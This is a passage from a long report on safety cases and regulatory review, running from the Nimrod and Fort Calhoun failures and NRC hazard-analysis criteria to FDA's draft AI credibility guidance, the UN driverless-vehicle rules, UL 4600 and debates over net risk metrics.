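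Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard this complaint about audits. Haddon-Cave cited testimony to that inquiry from Major Holden, a former railway inspector, who said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. Holden said they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### What the military changed

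Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. The armed forces and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", a term since used again for AI, because their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had similarly advised that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed.

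In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs that the government would create a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). But when the new Military Aviation Authority audited safety cases, it found that many still contained evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim. The authority commissioned a study, which reported in October 2016, and accepted its recommendations.

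In its manual, the authority now tells organisations to build a safety case around an explicit argument and to keep the case current throughout an aircraft's life. The case has to cover the operating context, hazard management, compliance with regulations, confidence in the case, and the organisation's system for managing air safety. The people accountable for the risk to life must use the case to show how they manage that risk.

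Several of these changes correspond to mistakes in the Nimrod case. A description of the operating context should show, for example, that crews use a duct throughout the flight. The assurance framework also contains open-ended questions. One of them, under "confidence", is about the main areas of concern in the other four subjects. An organisation can't answer that question with a simple yes, although it can still answer evasively.

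The authority did not take all of Haddon-Cave's advice. Its manual still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as an argument that a system "is safe".

### Does writing a case for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, who had dissented from the National Research Council's view of software failure probabilities in 1997, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she used the term narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. She worried that such an argument invites confirmation bias, in which people notice what supports their existing belief and overlook what doesn't. The bias can spread to the regulator. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised her as saying that regulators adopt the developer's way of thinking when they should act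 as adversaries.

Leveson also argues, in the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, that safety efforts are often not cost-effective, partly because they concentrate on showing compliance and start too late to affect the design.

Defenders of safety cases made two replies in the 2014 discussion. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf did not show the same bias "in spades", since they also review evidence from developers. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), part of a related exchange, he suspected that much less of the psychology applied to system safety than people had suggested. Another contributor agreed with Leveson that the bias was real but thought it affected every form of regulation. On a three-year rail project with 50 people, this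 contributor had found the safety case useful for explaining the work to the rail authority and for keeping track of hazards as staff came and went.

Haddon-Cave also defended the method, calling safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, even though the Nimrod safety case had given false reassurance. In the speech, he recommended an article by Kelly on common traps in safety cases. The traps include writing a case only to produce a document, using complicated diagrams that make readers overconfident, and having too few people with the skills to challenge a case.

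The Nimrod crash provides evidence for both sides. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" fits Leveson's account very well, and one of Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings was that safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe without examining why a hazard might make it unsafe. But the people responsible for checking the Nimrod safety case failed to read it properly, and a different format would not have fixed that.

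Prescriptive rules would not necessarily have done better. Suppose someone had thought in time to require a fire suppression system wherever fuel might reach a hot pipe. An inspector working from the documents would still have concluded that the Nimrod complied, because the safety case wrongly stated that the compartment had such a system. Under either approach, an inspector would have found that the system was missing by looking inside the compartment.

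For reviewers, Leveson's criticism still means that someone other than the person who wrote the case should look for reasons why the system might be dangerous. ONR's second leg partly provides for this by requiring an independent team to search the finished product for faults, using methods that the supplier did not choose.

### What researchers know about whether safety cases work

In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They warned that the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence. All three work at the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid developed much of the method, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success.

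They rejected some criticisms, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but thought others, including confirmation bias, deserved serious attention. The main earlier work on the effectiveness of safety cases, a 2017 NASA study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Reports on large projects that had used safety cases were little more than detailed anecdotes.

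Weak evidence for safety cases does not mean that they fail. Habli and colleagues pointed out that most safety activities lack good evidence because their effects are hard to measure. They also thought that whether safety cases have any effect was the wrong question, since their cost alone has an effect by taking money from other safety work. A regulator needs to know whether safety cases achieve more than the alternatives would for the same money, and for which systems.

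A direct test of whether safety cases reduce serious events would require many systems. Suppose that a type of system has one serious software-related event every five years on average, and that a good safety case halves the rate. The chance of having no event in five years would be 37 percent for a system without the case and 61 percent for a system with it. Five years without an event in one system would therefore be very little evidence that its safety case worked. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 47 comparable systems in each group.

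Researchers can run controlled experiments on narrower questions, such as which way of reading a document reveals more faults, but no company is likely to pay to put the same aircraft software through several complete approval processes. Habli and colleagues still outlined a study that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents required by an existing aviation software standard. As its long-term measure, the study would count software-related safety events over five years.

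They expected the effect of a more rigorous argument to depend on the system. It might make almost no difference for conventional wheel-braking software, because engineers already understand that software well, but it might reduce the number of safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They also suggested that too much mathematical formality could be counterproductive, because it makes an argument harder to discuss and can hide uncertainties that are difficult to formalise.

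Because full trials are so expensive, they recommended studying real projects and testing the steps by which a safety case is supposed to help. For example, researchers could observe whether design engineers change their view of a system when the people writing its safety case find a contradiction, and whether that depends on the writers' status.

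## 2010 to 2026: Criteria drawn from past failures

Escaping fuel probably caused the Nimrod fire, and fuel had escaped by the same route before, so a reviewer who knew the aircraft's history would have had a reason to ask about it. A failure-driven criterion turns such knowledge into a test. Someone works out what caused a known failure and states the condition that would have prevented it. The reviewer then needs a question that shows whether a new system meets that condition.

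NRC's *Research Information Letter 1101* applies this approach to hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could lose or degrade a safety function and for the constraints that would prevent it. The agency's Office of New Reactors asked for the document in December 2011 because its reviewers had no explicit guidance on judging applicants' hazard analyses of digital safety systems. Public standards explained how to carry out such an analysis but offered few criteria for evaluating the result. The office planned to try the new material first on mPower, a small reactor design.

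### From a fire to a question

On 7 June 2011 a circuit breaker caught fire at the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska. The reactor was shut down for refuelling, and flooding along the Missouri River had prolonged the outage. The fire briefly stopped the cooling of the spent fuel pool and made plant systems interact in unexpected ways.

NRC uses the fire as a case study in how to learn from a single event. The breaker failed because its design was based on a deficient specification of its connection to the bus bar, a metal bar that distributes current. The original breaker had connected to the bar at a silver-plated surface. The plating had prevented a hazard that nobody had written down, so the requirements did not protect against it. Neither the hazard analysis nor the later validation caught the omission.

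The next step is to identify the condition that would have prevented the fire. Row H-Hw-7 of the letter fits the case well, although NRC does not connect the two. It describes a replacement part that is supposedly equivalent to the old one but subtly different in a way that degrades a safety function. The row's two conditions are that the criteria for equivalence must be correct and complete, and that the new part must satisfy them. Its examples of differences to look for are timing, the ability to separate a signal from noise, and the replacement of fixed logic with programmable logic.

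The letter leaves the fourth step to NRC's licensing offices, which can select rows and turn the conditions into review criteria. For this row, a reviewer could ask which properties of the old part the safety function depended on, and how the applicant identified them. The second question matters more, because an applicant who had never noticed the silver plating could still answer the first with a long, confident list that left it out.

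This row would also fail if a reviewer treated its three examples as a checklist. None of them concerns the surface where two conductors meet, so that reviewer would have approved the Fort Calhoun breaker.

How useful the criterion is depends on how far its author generalises from the event:

| Possible criterion | What it does for the reviewer |
| --- | --- |
| The breaker meets the bus bar at a silver-plated surface | Easy to check, but no help with other equipment |
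| The criteria for calling a replacement "equivalent" are complete | Covers breakers, processors and sensors, but the reviewer must judge completeness |
| The requirements are not deficient | Covers a large share of bad designs and gives almost no direction |

### Contributory hazards

Most of the letter deals with weaknesses that arise long before a part fails. NRC calls these contributory hazards and concentrates on those that come from engineering organisations, processes and methods. It lists them in about 130 rows across twenty tables. Each row pairs a scenario with one or more conditions that reduce the "hazard space", the combinations of circumstances that could degrade a safety function.

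In one row, an organisation rewards people for meeting budgets and deadlines at the expense of safety. The pressure to cut costs around the Nimrod safety case would belong there. In another, a manager interrupts someone during a demanding task, which makes mistakes more likely. The condition requires people to finish such tasks, or at least reach a stable point, before switching. A third row covers a component that worked in an earlier project but relies on assumptions that no longer hold. The applicant must requalify the component for its new environment.

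These rows have an advantage over Brookhaven's 2008 list because each condition is listed with the danger it is meant to prevent. If that danger cannot arise in a system, the applicant can argue that the condition is unnecessary. NRC suggests that applicants could use the same reasoning to drop provisions of existing standards that contribute nothing to safety.

The letter also has some of the same problems as the earlier lists. Apostolakis thought a list of 52 items was too long, and this document has more than twice as many rows. Licensing offices are supposed to choose the rows that suit a project, so the review depends heavily on their choice. Many of the conditions are hard to verify. One requires the allocation of safety requirements to be "complete, correct, consistent, and unambiguous". A reviewer could show with a counterexample that this condition isn't met, but could hardly confirm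 that it is.

Of the 23 rows on inadequate system requirements, six have no condition of their own. They cover problems such as inconsistent requirements and backups that introduce hidden dependencies. All six refer to the same three conditions: a team with high competence in several disciplines writes the requirements, a different and independent team reviews them, and the second team knows how to find the relevant kinds of mistake. This is sensible advice, but for these six problems the reviewer ends up assessing the people because the letter has no specific test for the product.

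### Why the letter has checklists but no risk numbers

NRC left probabilities out of the letter, except for hardware components. Unlike a worn part, a misunderstood requirement can affect many parts of a system in many ways. According to NRC, engineers do not control the relevant variables well enough even to identify all the contributors and their interactions. The effects are also non-linear, so doubling the schedule pressure on a team, for example, need not double the number of dangerous mistakes.

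The NRC's advisers took a similar position: they wanted the agency to understand failure modes before it paid for more probability models. But a reviewer with 130 possible concerns then has no figures for deciding which to pursue first. The letter does rank the remedies. The applicant should first try to prevent a hazard, then to eliminate it, then to contain it, and should rely on detecting and mitigating it only as a last resort.

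The letter's checklists, unlike its conditions, are meant to remind people of hazards that an analysis may have missed. Considering the listed items isn't enough to pass a review. NRC compiled the checklists from several sources, including a NASA engineering handbook and a guide to hazards in semiconductor manufacturing, and describes their purpose as "to stimulate thought from different perspectives". They include earthquakes, static electricity, tree roots and mud daubers, which are wasps that build mud nests.

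Another list covers a plant's operating modes, such as starting up, running at full power or refuelling with the reactor vessel open. An analyst who considers only full power could miss hazards that arise in other modes. Fort Calhoun, for example, had been shut down for two months when its breaker caught fire.

### What the failure records contain

Brookhaven began collecting software failures before it wrote its criteria. According to the minutes of the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, Martinez-Guridi reported in June 2006 that the team had searched 22 years of reports from US plants for the word "software". With a few additions from other sources, the team found 130 software failures in 113 reports. It then analysed the 45 most recent.

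In 31 of the 45 failures, the software kept running and produced wrong results that were not evident. A watchdog timer would not catch such failures. Requirements analysis was the main cause in 16 failures (36 percent), and operation and maintenance in 12 (27 percent). Some type of dependent failure occurred in 29 of the 45.

The table pairs three of these findings with conditions from the eventual result of the 2011 request. NRC did not make these pairings, and the questions are only suggestions.

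| Finding among the 45 failures | A matching condition in the letter | What a reviewer could ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 gave wrong results that were not evident | Monitor the software for outputs that are impossible in the real plant | What would reveal an output that is wrong but possible? |
| 16 arose in requirements analysis | An independent team reviews the requirements | What did that team find, and what changed as a result? |
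| 29 involved dependent failure | Identify everything that affects a safety function, and verify the result independently | How did the applicant search for shared software, data and services? |

The first row shows why a reviewer has to consider more than the condition. Suppose a tank is half full and its gauge can read from 0 to 100 percent. A monitor would reject a reading of 140 percent, but it would accept 70 percent, which is also wrong and could be more dangerous because the operators would believe it.

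The second finding limits what testing can do. NRC warns that simulation and testing alone cannot catch failures that stem from inadequate requirements.

The 45 failures come from events that plants had to report, and the keyword search would have missed any report that described a software fault in other words, so they are not a random sample. Wrong results, the most common failure in the record, may be undercounted because nobody reports an error they don't notice. The reports lacked figures on how much the software had been used.

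In the 2026 Idaho National Laboratory review cited earlier, Liu and colleagues found that digital systems were involved in 1.37 percent of reports of safety-significant events in 2016 and 5.56 percent in 2023. The increase is based on few events, only 43 over the whole period. Digital failures also caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns in those years, about 5.6 percent of the total.

The broader industry database covers many more failures, but it is less useful for writing criteria because most entries don't include a cause. Many reports include the function the plant lost but not the diagnostic detail that would explain why. Without that detail, nobody can carry out the second of the four steps. The known causes may also be unrepresentative, because some kinds of fault are easier to diagnose than others.

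How often a type of system fails is a poor guide to which criteria matter. Radiation monitors and plant process computers account for 338 of the 636 failures in the industry database, so a regulator who wrote criteria in proportion to the number of reports would devote about half its effort to them. Liu and colleagues point out that many of these systems only monitor or support other functions, so frequent failures do not make them important to accident risk.

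Surveys also give different rates of shared failures. Brookhaven analysed 45 software events in 2006 and found dependent failures in 64 percent of them. In a later Brookhaven study of 97 digital events from 2005 to 2015, 18 events, or about 19 percent, were potential or confirmed common cause failures. The first figure covers any type of dependent failure in software events, and the second covers common cause failures in digital systems generally. Neither is a reliable estimate for a new system.

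Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their screening involved judgement. Analysts found 206 candidate reports by keyword and kept 43 after reading them. The paper gives no measure of how often two analysts would have made the same decision. A regulator that builds criteria on such records therefore depends on judgement in both the choice of events and the choice of lessons.

Medical regulators had a much larger record of failures for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. One software fault made a pump register a single keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered a rate of 10 could get 100. The FDA's guidance for new pumps, completed in 2014, asks manufacturers for a safety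 case and lists hazards it should address, including software errors and user mistakes. Past failures clearly influenced the guidance, but the record can't show whether the safety cases made pumps safer, because even a fall in recalls after 2014 could reflect new designs or changes in reporting.

### Do specific questions help reviewers find faults?

Failure-driven criteria are meant partly to make reviewers more consistent. NRC's *Research Information Letter 1001* (May 2011) describes a typical disagreement about a safety system with four redundant channels that all run the same software. Some parties argued that the software was not a significant source of common cause failure because its developers had taken defensive measures, such as fixing in advance which computing resources each task could use. NRC staff did not think the evidence was strong enough. Both sides knew about the hazard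 but disagreed about how much evidence would be enough, so a table row describing the hazard would not have settled the matter.

Specific criteria might still help a reviewer notice a fault. Software researchers have tested a similar idea on requirements documents. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading such a document in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, and their experiment has been widely repeated. Porter and Votta later repeated it with professional developers and described both versions in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

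The first experiment used 48 graduate students in computer science, and the second used 18 developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. Each team of three inspected two documents. One was for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, and it had 24 pages and 42 known faults. The other was for a car's cruise control, and it had 31 pages and 26 known faults. The researchers had not planted any of the faults.

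Every reader received a list of fault types, such as missing functions and ambiguous information. Unguided readers got no other help. Checklist readers also got general questions drawn from industrial checklists, such as whether the document clearly defined all interfaces. The remaining readers each followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types. Team members had different scenarios so that together they covered more of the document.

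The 42 faults in the water-level document illustrate why the work was divided. Suppose each of three readers finds 14. The team has found a third of the faults if they all find the same 14, and all of the faults if their findings don't overlap. Real teams fall somewhere in between, and the scenarios were supposed to reduce the overlap.

Among both students and professionals, teams that used scenarios found a larger share of the known faults than the others. Checklist readers did no better than unguided readers. Team meetings after the individual reading brought no net gain, because the faults first noticed in the meeting were offset by faults that individuals had found but never reported there. The percentages differed between students and professionals, but almost all the statistical tests gave the same result for both groups.

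On his research page at the University of Maryland, Porter reports that readers with scenarios were no less effective than other readers at finding defects their scenarios did not target. This matters for regulators because a criterion drawn from past failures would not be worth adopting if it helped reviewers find old kinds of failure but made them miss new ones.

The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the team is the unit that counts. The experimental plan assigned the inspections as follows:

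| Reading method | Inspections by student teams | Inspections by professional teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | 13 | 4 |
| Checklist | 8 | 4 |
| Scenario | 11 | 4 |

The result for professionals therefore comes from six teams and only four inspections for each method. Teams that used scenarios in the first round had to use them again in the second, so that the procedures would not influence how they read without them. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they could not tell whether the teams that used only scenarios were simply better.

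In an independent replication, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) used the original researchers' materials but found no evidence that scenarios worked better. They described difficulties in applying the materials in a setting where skills and culture differed. Porter's page nevertheless describes the replications by several other groups as consistent with the original findings. The benefit of scenarios is therefore plausible but not settled, and may depend on who the readers are.

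The results of these experiments apply only partly to regulation. The participants looked for faults in short documents written largely in a formal notation, whereas a regulator may have to read thousands of pages and judge whether an argument supports a decision. The researchers also counted only faults they knew about, so missing any others did not lower a participant's score. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the ability to find a kind of problem that no expert has recognised.

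The experiments do resemble a regulator's work in one way, because four of the eight fault types were omissions, such as missing functions and interfaces. An omission also ruined both the Nimrod safety case and the model of two channels with a common program. The general checklist did not help the readers, and many of the criteria in the nuclear lists resemble its question about whether all interfaces are clearly defined. If the original result holds, a regulator should replace "dependencies are addressed" with "trace each signal from the sensor to the valve and record every shared part".

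No one appears to have run a direct trial of these reading methods on safety cases, or of whether failure-driven criteria improve a regulator's decisions. Such a trial would be much cheaper than one that measured accidents. Researchers could give teams of reviewers the same safety cases with known flaws and vary only the guidance. Suppose unguided teams find half the flaws on average, better guidance raises this to 65 percent, and teams using the same method typically differ by about 12 percentage points. About a dozen teams per method would then give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. A positive result would show that reviewers found more flaws, but not that the systems they approved were safer.

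### Failures that have not happened yet

A criterion based on past failures may be useless against a new kind of failure. Aldemir and colleagues had faced the same difficulty when they required models to predict future failures. NRC acknowledges this limit in the letter. Its staff chose scenarios from problems in recent licensing reviews and assumed that those problems indicated a trend. They expected new problems to appear, for instance in systems built on chips whose logic can be programmed after manufacture. They wanted the agency to go through several cycles of learning with the letter before applying it more widely.

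Including failures from other industries makes the record larger. Brookhaven examined 48 software failures from ten industries, and Martinez-Guridi told the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the ways software failed there were relevant to nuclear plants. Bonaca asked whether software in those industries had to meet the same quality requirements. Chu replied that the requirements varied widely and that the team had not examined the differences. Failures from other industries are therefore good evidence that software can fail in a particular way, but not of how often it would fail that way in a nuclear plant.

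A more general remedy is to list the ways a control action can go wrong, whatever the cause, as one row of the letter does. A command may fail to arrive, arrive when it is not needed, carry the wrong value, or come at the wrong time or out of sequence. It may also last too long or not long enough, or interfere with another command. An analyst can apply the list to the command that opens a relief valve and ask what happens if the valve stays open ten seconds too long, even if no plant has had that accident. Because the list does not cover causes, it can show that a late command would be dangerous but not which programming error would delay it.

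Designers can also reduce the number of things that could happen. The letter argues that a regulator can be sure a system is safe only if someone can verify it, which requires that one part cannot interfere with another and that the whole is simple enough to understand. The conditions therefore favour designs that avoid unnecessary interrupts and schedule tasks in advance.

Simplifying a system can greatly reduce the number of cases to test. A controller with 20 independent on-off settings has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If the designers remove ten of the settings, 1,024 combinations remain, and a test team could try them all. The simplification also rules out failures that nobody had thought of, along with those already on record, but the removed settings may have had a use.

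When designers cannot make a system simple enough, they are left to assume that something unknown will go wrong. For the NRC's 2011 letter, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory interviewed more than 30 experts in seven countries and brought ten of them together for two days. The experts concluded that no single kind of evidence, such as testing or an audit of the development process, could give adequate assurance. They recommended combining different kinds so that one could cover gaps in another. If the combined evidence still did not show that the remaining uncertainties were harmless, the plant should have different protective measures that do not depend on complex software.

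An independent backup is the only one of these remedies that can work against a failure nobody imagined, but it has to actually be independent. The later letter warns that adding backups can create hidden dependencies, and Limerick's main and backup systems shared the modules that pass commands to pumps and valves. Based on the known failures, a reviewer of such a system can start by checking the equipment, software and data that the main and backup systems both need.

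## 2024 to 2026: How medicines, vehicle and nuclear regulators test AI components

An engineer can't trace a command through a trained model line by line, as they can with ordinary control software, because the model's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit example data. A reviewer has to judge the model mainly by that data and its test results, and good results in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, a model that reads X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training images may do worse at a hospital with different scanners. So a regulator first needs to know what the developer wants to use the model for.

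### Seven steps for a drug company's model

FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It excludes AI used for drug discovery and for office tasks that affect neither patients nor study results. FDA adapted its main ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

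The running example is an invented Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor, meaning the company behind the trial, now wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The sponsor defines the question. Here it is which participants do not need monitoring in hospital.
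2. The sponsor defines the "context of use", which is the model's role and scope. This model predicts each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results, and nothing else enters into the decision.
3. The sponsor assesses the model risk.
4. The sponsor writes a plan for showing that the model is credible in that context, preferably after discussing it with FDA.
5. The sponsor carries out the plan.
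6. The sponsor reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. The sponsor and FDA consider whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk in the third step has two parts. Model influence is the weight the model's output carries compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer to the question could do and how likely that harm is. The sponsor rates the two separately, and together they determine how much evidence the model needs.

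Both ratings are high for Drug A. In FDA's other example, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and its overall risk medium.

A sponsor can lower the influence rating by adding a second check, but not the consequence rating, which FDA wants set independently of how the model is used.

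### One model, two uses

Neither example has a low consequence, and FDA takes both only as far as the third step. Extending the Drug A case with invented numbers shows what the ratings change. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, and that the model flags 19 of them along with 196 of the 980 who would not.

If the sponsor uses the model to decide who can leave the hospital, 785 people go home, and one of them has a life-threatening reaction there. If everyone instead stays in hospital and the sponsor uses the model only to choose who gives an extra blood sample for a study of early warning signs, the same errors lead to 196 unnecessary samples and one missing sample. The model has the same influence in both cases, because its output alone determines the choice, but in the second case the consequence of an error is low.

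FDA wants confidence intervals on all performance estimates. If the model catches 19 of 20 reactions, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 75 to 99.9 percent. At 75 percent, five of every 20 people with the reaction would go home. That uncertainty is tolerable for choosing blood samples, but to send people home, the sponsor might want to show with 95 percent confidence that the model catches at least 95 percent of reactions. This takes 59 reactions without a miss, or about 2,950 participants if 2 percent of them react. Even then, the model might miss one reaction in 20, and the draft has no threshold for deciding whether that is acceptable.

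The test data must also be independent of the data the sponsor used to build the model, for instance data from another trial or health system. If a doctor can overrule the model, the sponsor should test the doctor and the model together, because a doctor who nearly always follows the model adds little protection, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

When the evidence falls short, there are five possible outcomes. The sponsor can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, such as a blood test before discharge for Drug A. It can also test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or try a different modelling approach. The fifth outcome is to reject or revise the context of use. For example, the model could still be adequate for choosing blood samples even if it is inadequate for sending people home.

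FDA's approach is close to the nuclear industry's view that the right level of detail depends on the decision. It also has the same gap, since FDA asks for evidence "commensurate with" the risk but leaves the amount to judgement. Agreeing the plan before the tests helps, as it does in ONR's reviews of custom-built systems.

FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft, according to *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug development, asked for a clearer explanation of the risk matrix. Duke University's health policy institute pointed out that the examples covered only harm to patients, although the scope seemed to include harm to the information behind a regulatory decision. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, wanted a definition of "model".

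The biotechnology group BIO pointed out that sponsors often buy models from vendors and cannot see everything inside them, yet FDA may request a high-risk model's architecture, training data and training method. BIO wanted a way for vendors to give FDA this information without losing their trade secrets.

### Still a draft in late 2026

FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the drug guidances issued between 12 January and 20 October 2026. But in June the agency completed M15, an international guideline on using models in drug development generally.

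In January, FDA (2026) announced that it had agreed with the European Medicines Agency on ten principles for AI in drug development. They include a clear context of use and management of the model over its life cycle, but they are voluntary, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026). In July, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that FDA's drug centre had since made plans for guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

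Several of the FDA's senior AI officials left in 2026. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the 2025 draft lists as a contact, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that the departures had not changed policy on how drug companies use AI. She also said that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which she called "very slow" for AI.

### The United Nations rules on automated driving

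Vehicle regulators have made more progress on binding rules. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts. One, UN Regulation 185, sets conditions for approving vehicles from small quadricycles to buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries without an approval system. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

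An earlier UN rule, for systems that keep a car in its lane in slow motorway traffic, relied on tests. At a session in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the new drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

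The safety case must show that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk, as the law firm Sidley explained when the global regulation was still a draft (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities judge whether the test environments were suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

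A simulator used to test vehicles is also a safety model, so its adequacy has to be judged too. If it models the poor visibility caused by rain but not the longer braking distance, a vehicle that avoids every pedestrian in simulation could still hit one on a wet road. UN News (2026) reported that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria.

Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. The audit examines how the company finds and controls hazards, while the safety case concerns the driving system. A regulator needs both because British inquiries found that some auditors had followed the paperwork without checking whether the safety case was adequate.

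"Unreasonable risk" is no more exact than the nuclear regulators' "sufficient detail", so its meaning depends heavily on how authorities interpret it. The forum's experts have been drafting guidance to make interpretation more uniform, and a restructured version was due at their September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that an earlier draft covered the structure of a safety case, the tests authorities use to confirm it, and thresholds for reporting dangerous events.

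The definition of "other road users" was still under discussion in May, when the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours that a system might meet, and some asked whether including animals would require vehicles to respond to insects. They agreed to return to the question in July, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, described the rules as "use-case agnostic", meaning they apply to any type of automated driving. The manufacturer has to state the use by defining the roads, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. A safety case for a taxi on dry city streets would not support driving the same vehicle on a snowy motorway.

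### Prompts for assessors in UL 4600

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, gives assessors more specific help. It requires a safety case and lists topics, called prompts, that the developer must consider. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles.

The prompts come in four grades. A developer must address every mandatory prompt and may skip a "required" one only if it cannot apply to the product, for example a prompt about machine learning when the product has none. Developers must give a written reason for skipping a "highly recommended" prompt, and prompts in the lowest grade are optional. An independent assessor then checks whether the safety case deals with the prompts and whether its arguments are sound. The mandatory prompts set a minimum requirement, which Brookhaven's unweighted list lacked.

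Many such prompts are failure-driven criteria. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, partly because its software expected pedestrians to cross only at official crosswalks. A prompt about people crossing elsewhere would have given an assessor a reason to ask how the software handled them. But the developer could have simply claimed that the vehicle detects all pedestrians, and an assessor who accepted that claim would have been treating the prompts as a checklist. The assessor needs to ask for the test results and check whether the tests included people in the middle of the road at night.

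### Why one risk figure is not enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600. With the law professor William Widen, he has argued against judging automated vehicles only by whether they reduce total deaths. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept that such vehicles should be at least as safe overall as human drivers, but add five criteria. The vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or drive negligently, and developers should follow industry safety standards, reduce each specific risk as regulators require, and deal with ethical concerns such as who takes the blame for a crash.

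Part of Koopman and Widen's case is statistical. People in the United States drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and robotaxi companies at the time claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 96 percent chance of covering three million miles without a death, and even a fleet ten times as dangerous would have about a two in three chance. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers would take about 222 million miles without a death.

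A fair comparison is also hard to make. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a company can beat the average driver by driving on safer roads. New cars also have safety features that older cars lack. Suppose that over the same distance, ordinary cars have 100 crashes, new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 with human drivers, and the same new cars have 90 with computer drivers. The company could truthfully advertise 10 percent fewer crashes than ordinary cars, although its computer driver has increased the new car's crashes by an eighth. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

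They also warn about common cause failures. Every vehicle in a fleet has the same computer driver, so a bad software update or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights could cause many crashes at once. A forecast that treats crashes as independent would have the same flaw as the two-channel calculation that left out the shared program.

Other objections would apply even if the figures were perfect. The researcher Noah Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives, but the public might still reject it. The law also does not excuse a negligent driver for having a good record, and US regulators already act on particular faults. For example, they had Tesla recall cars that rolled through stop signs, without first showing that the cars were more dangerous overall.

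Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that a vehicle should go into use once it reduces deaths at all, because people die while everyone waits for a better one. If vehicles that were really 10 percent safer could replace every car in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, each year of delay would lead to 4,000 avoidable deaths.

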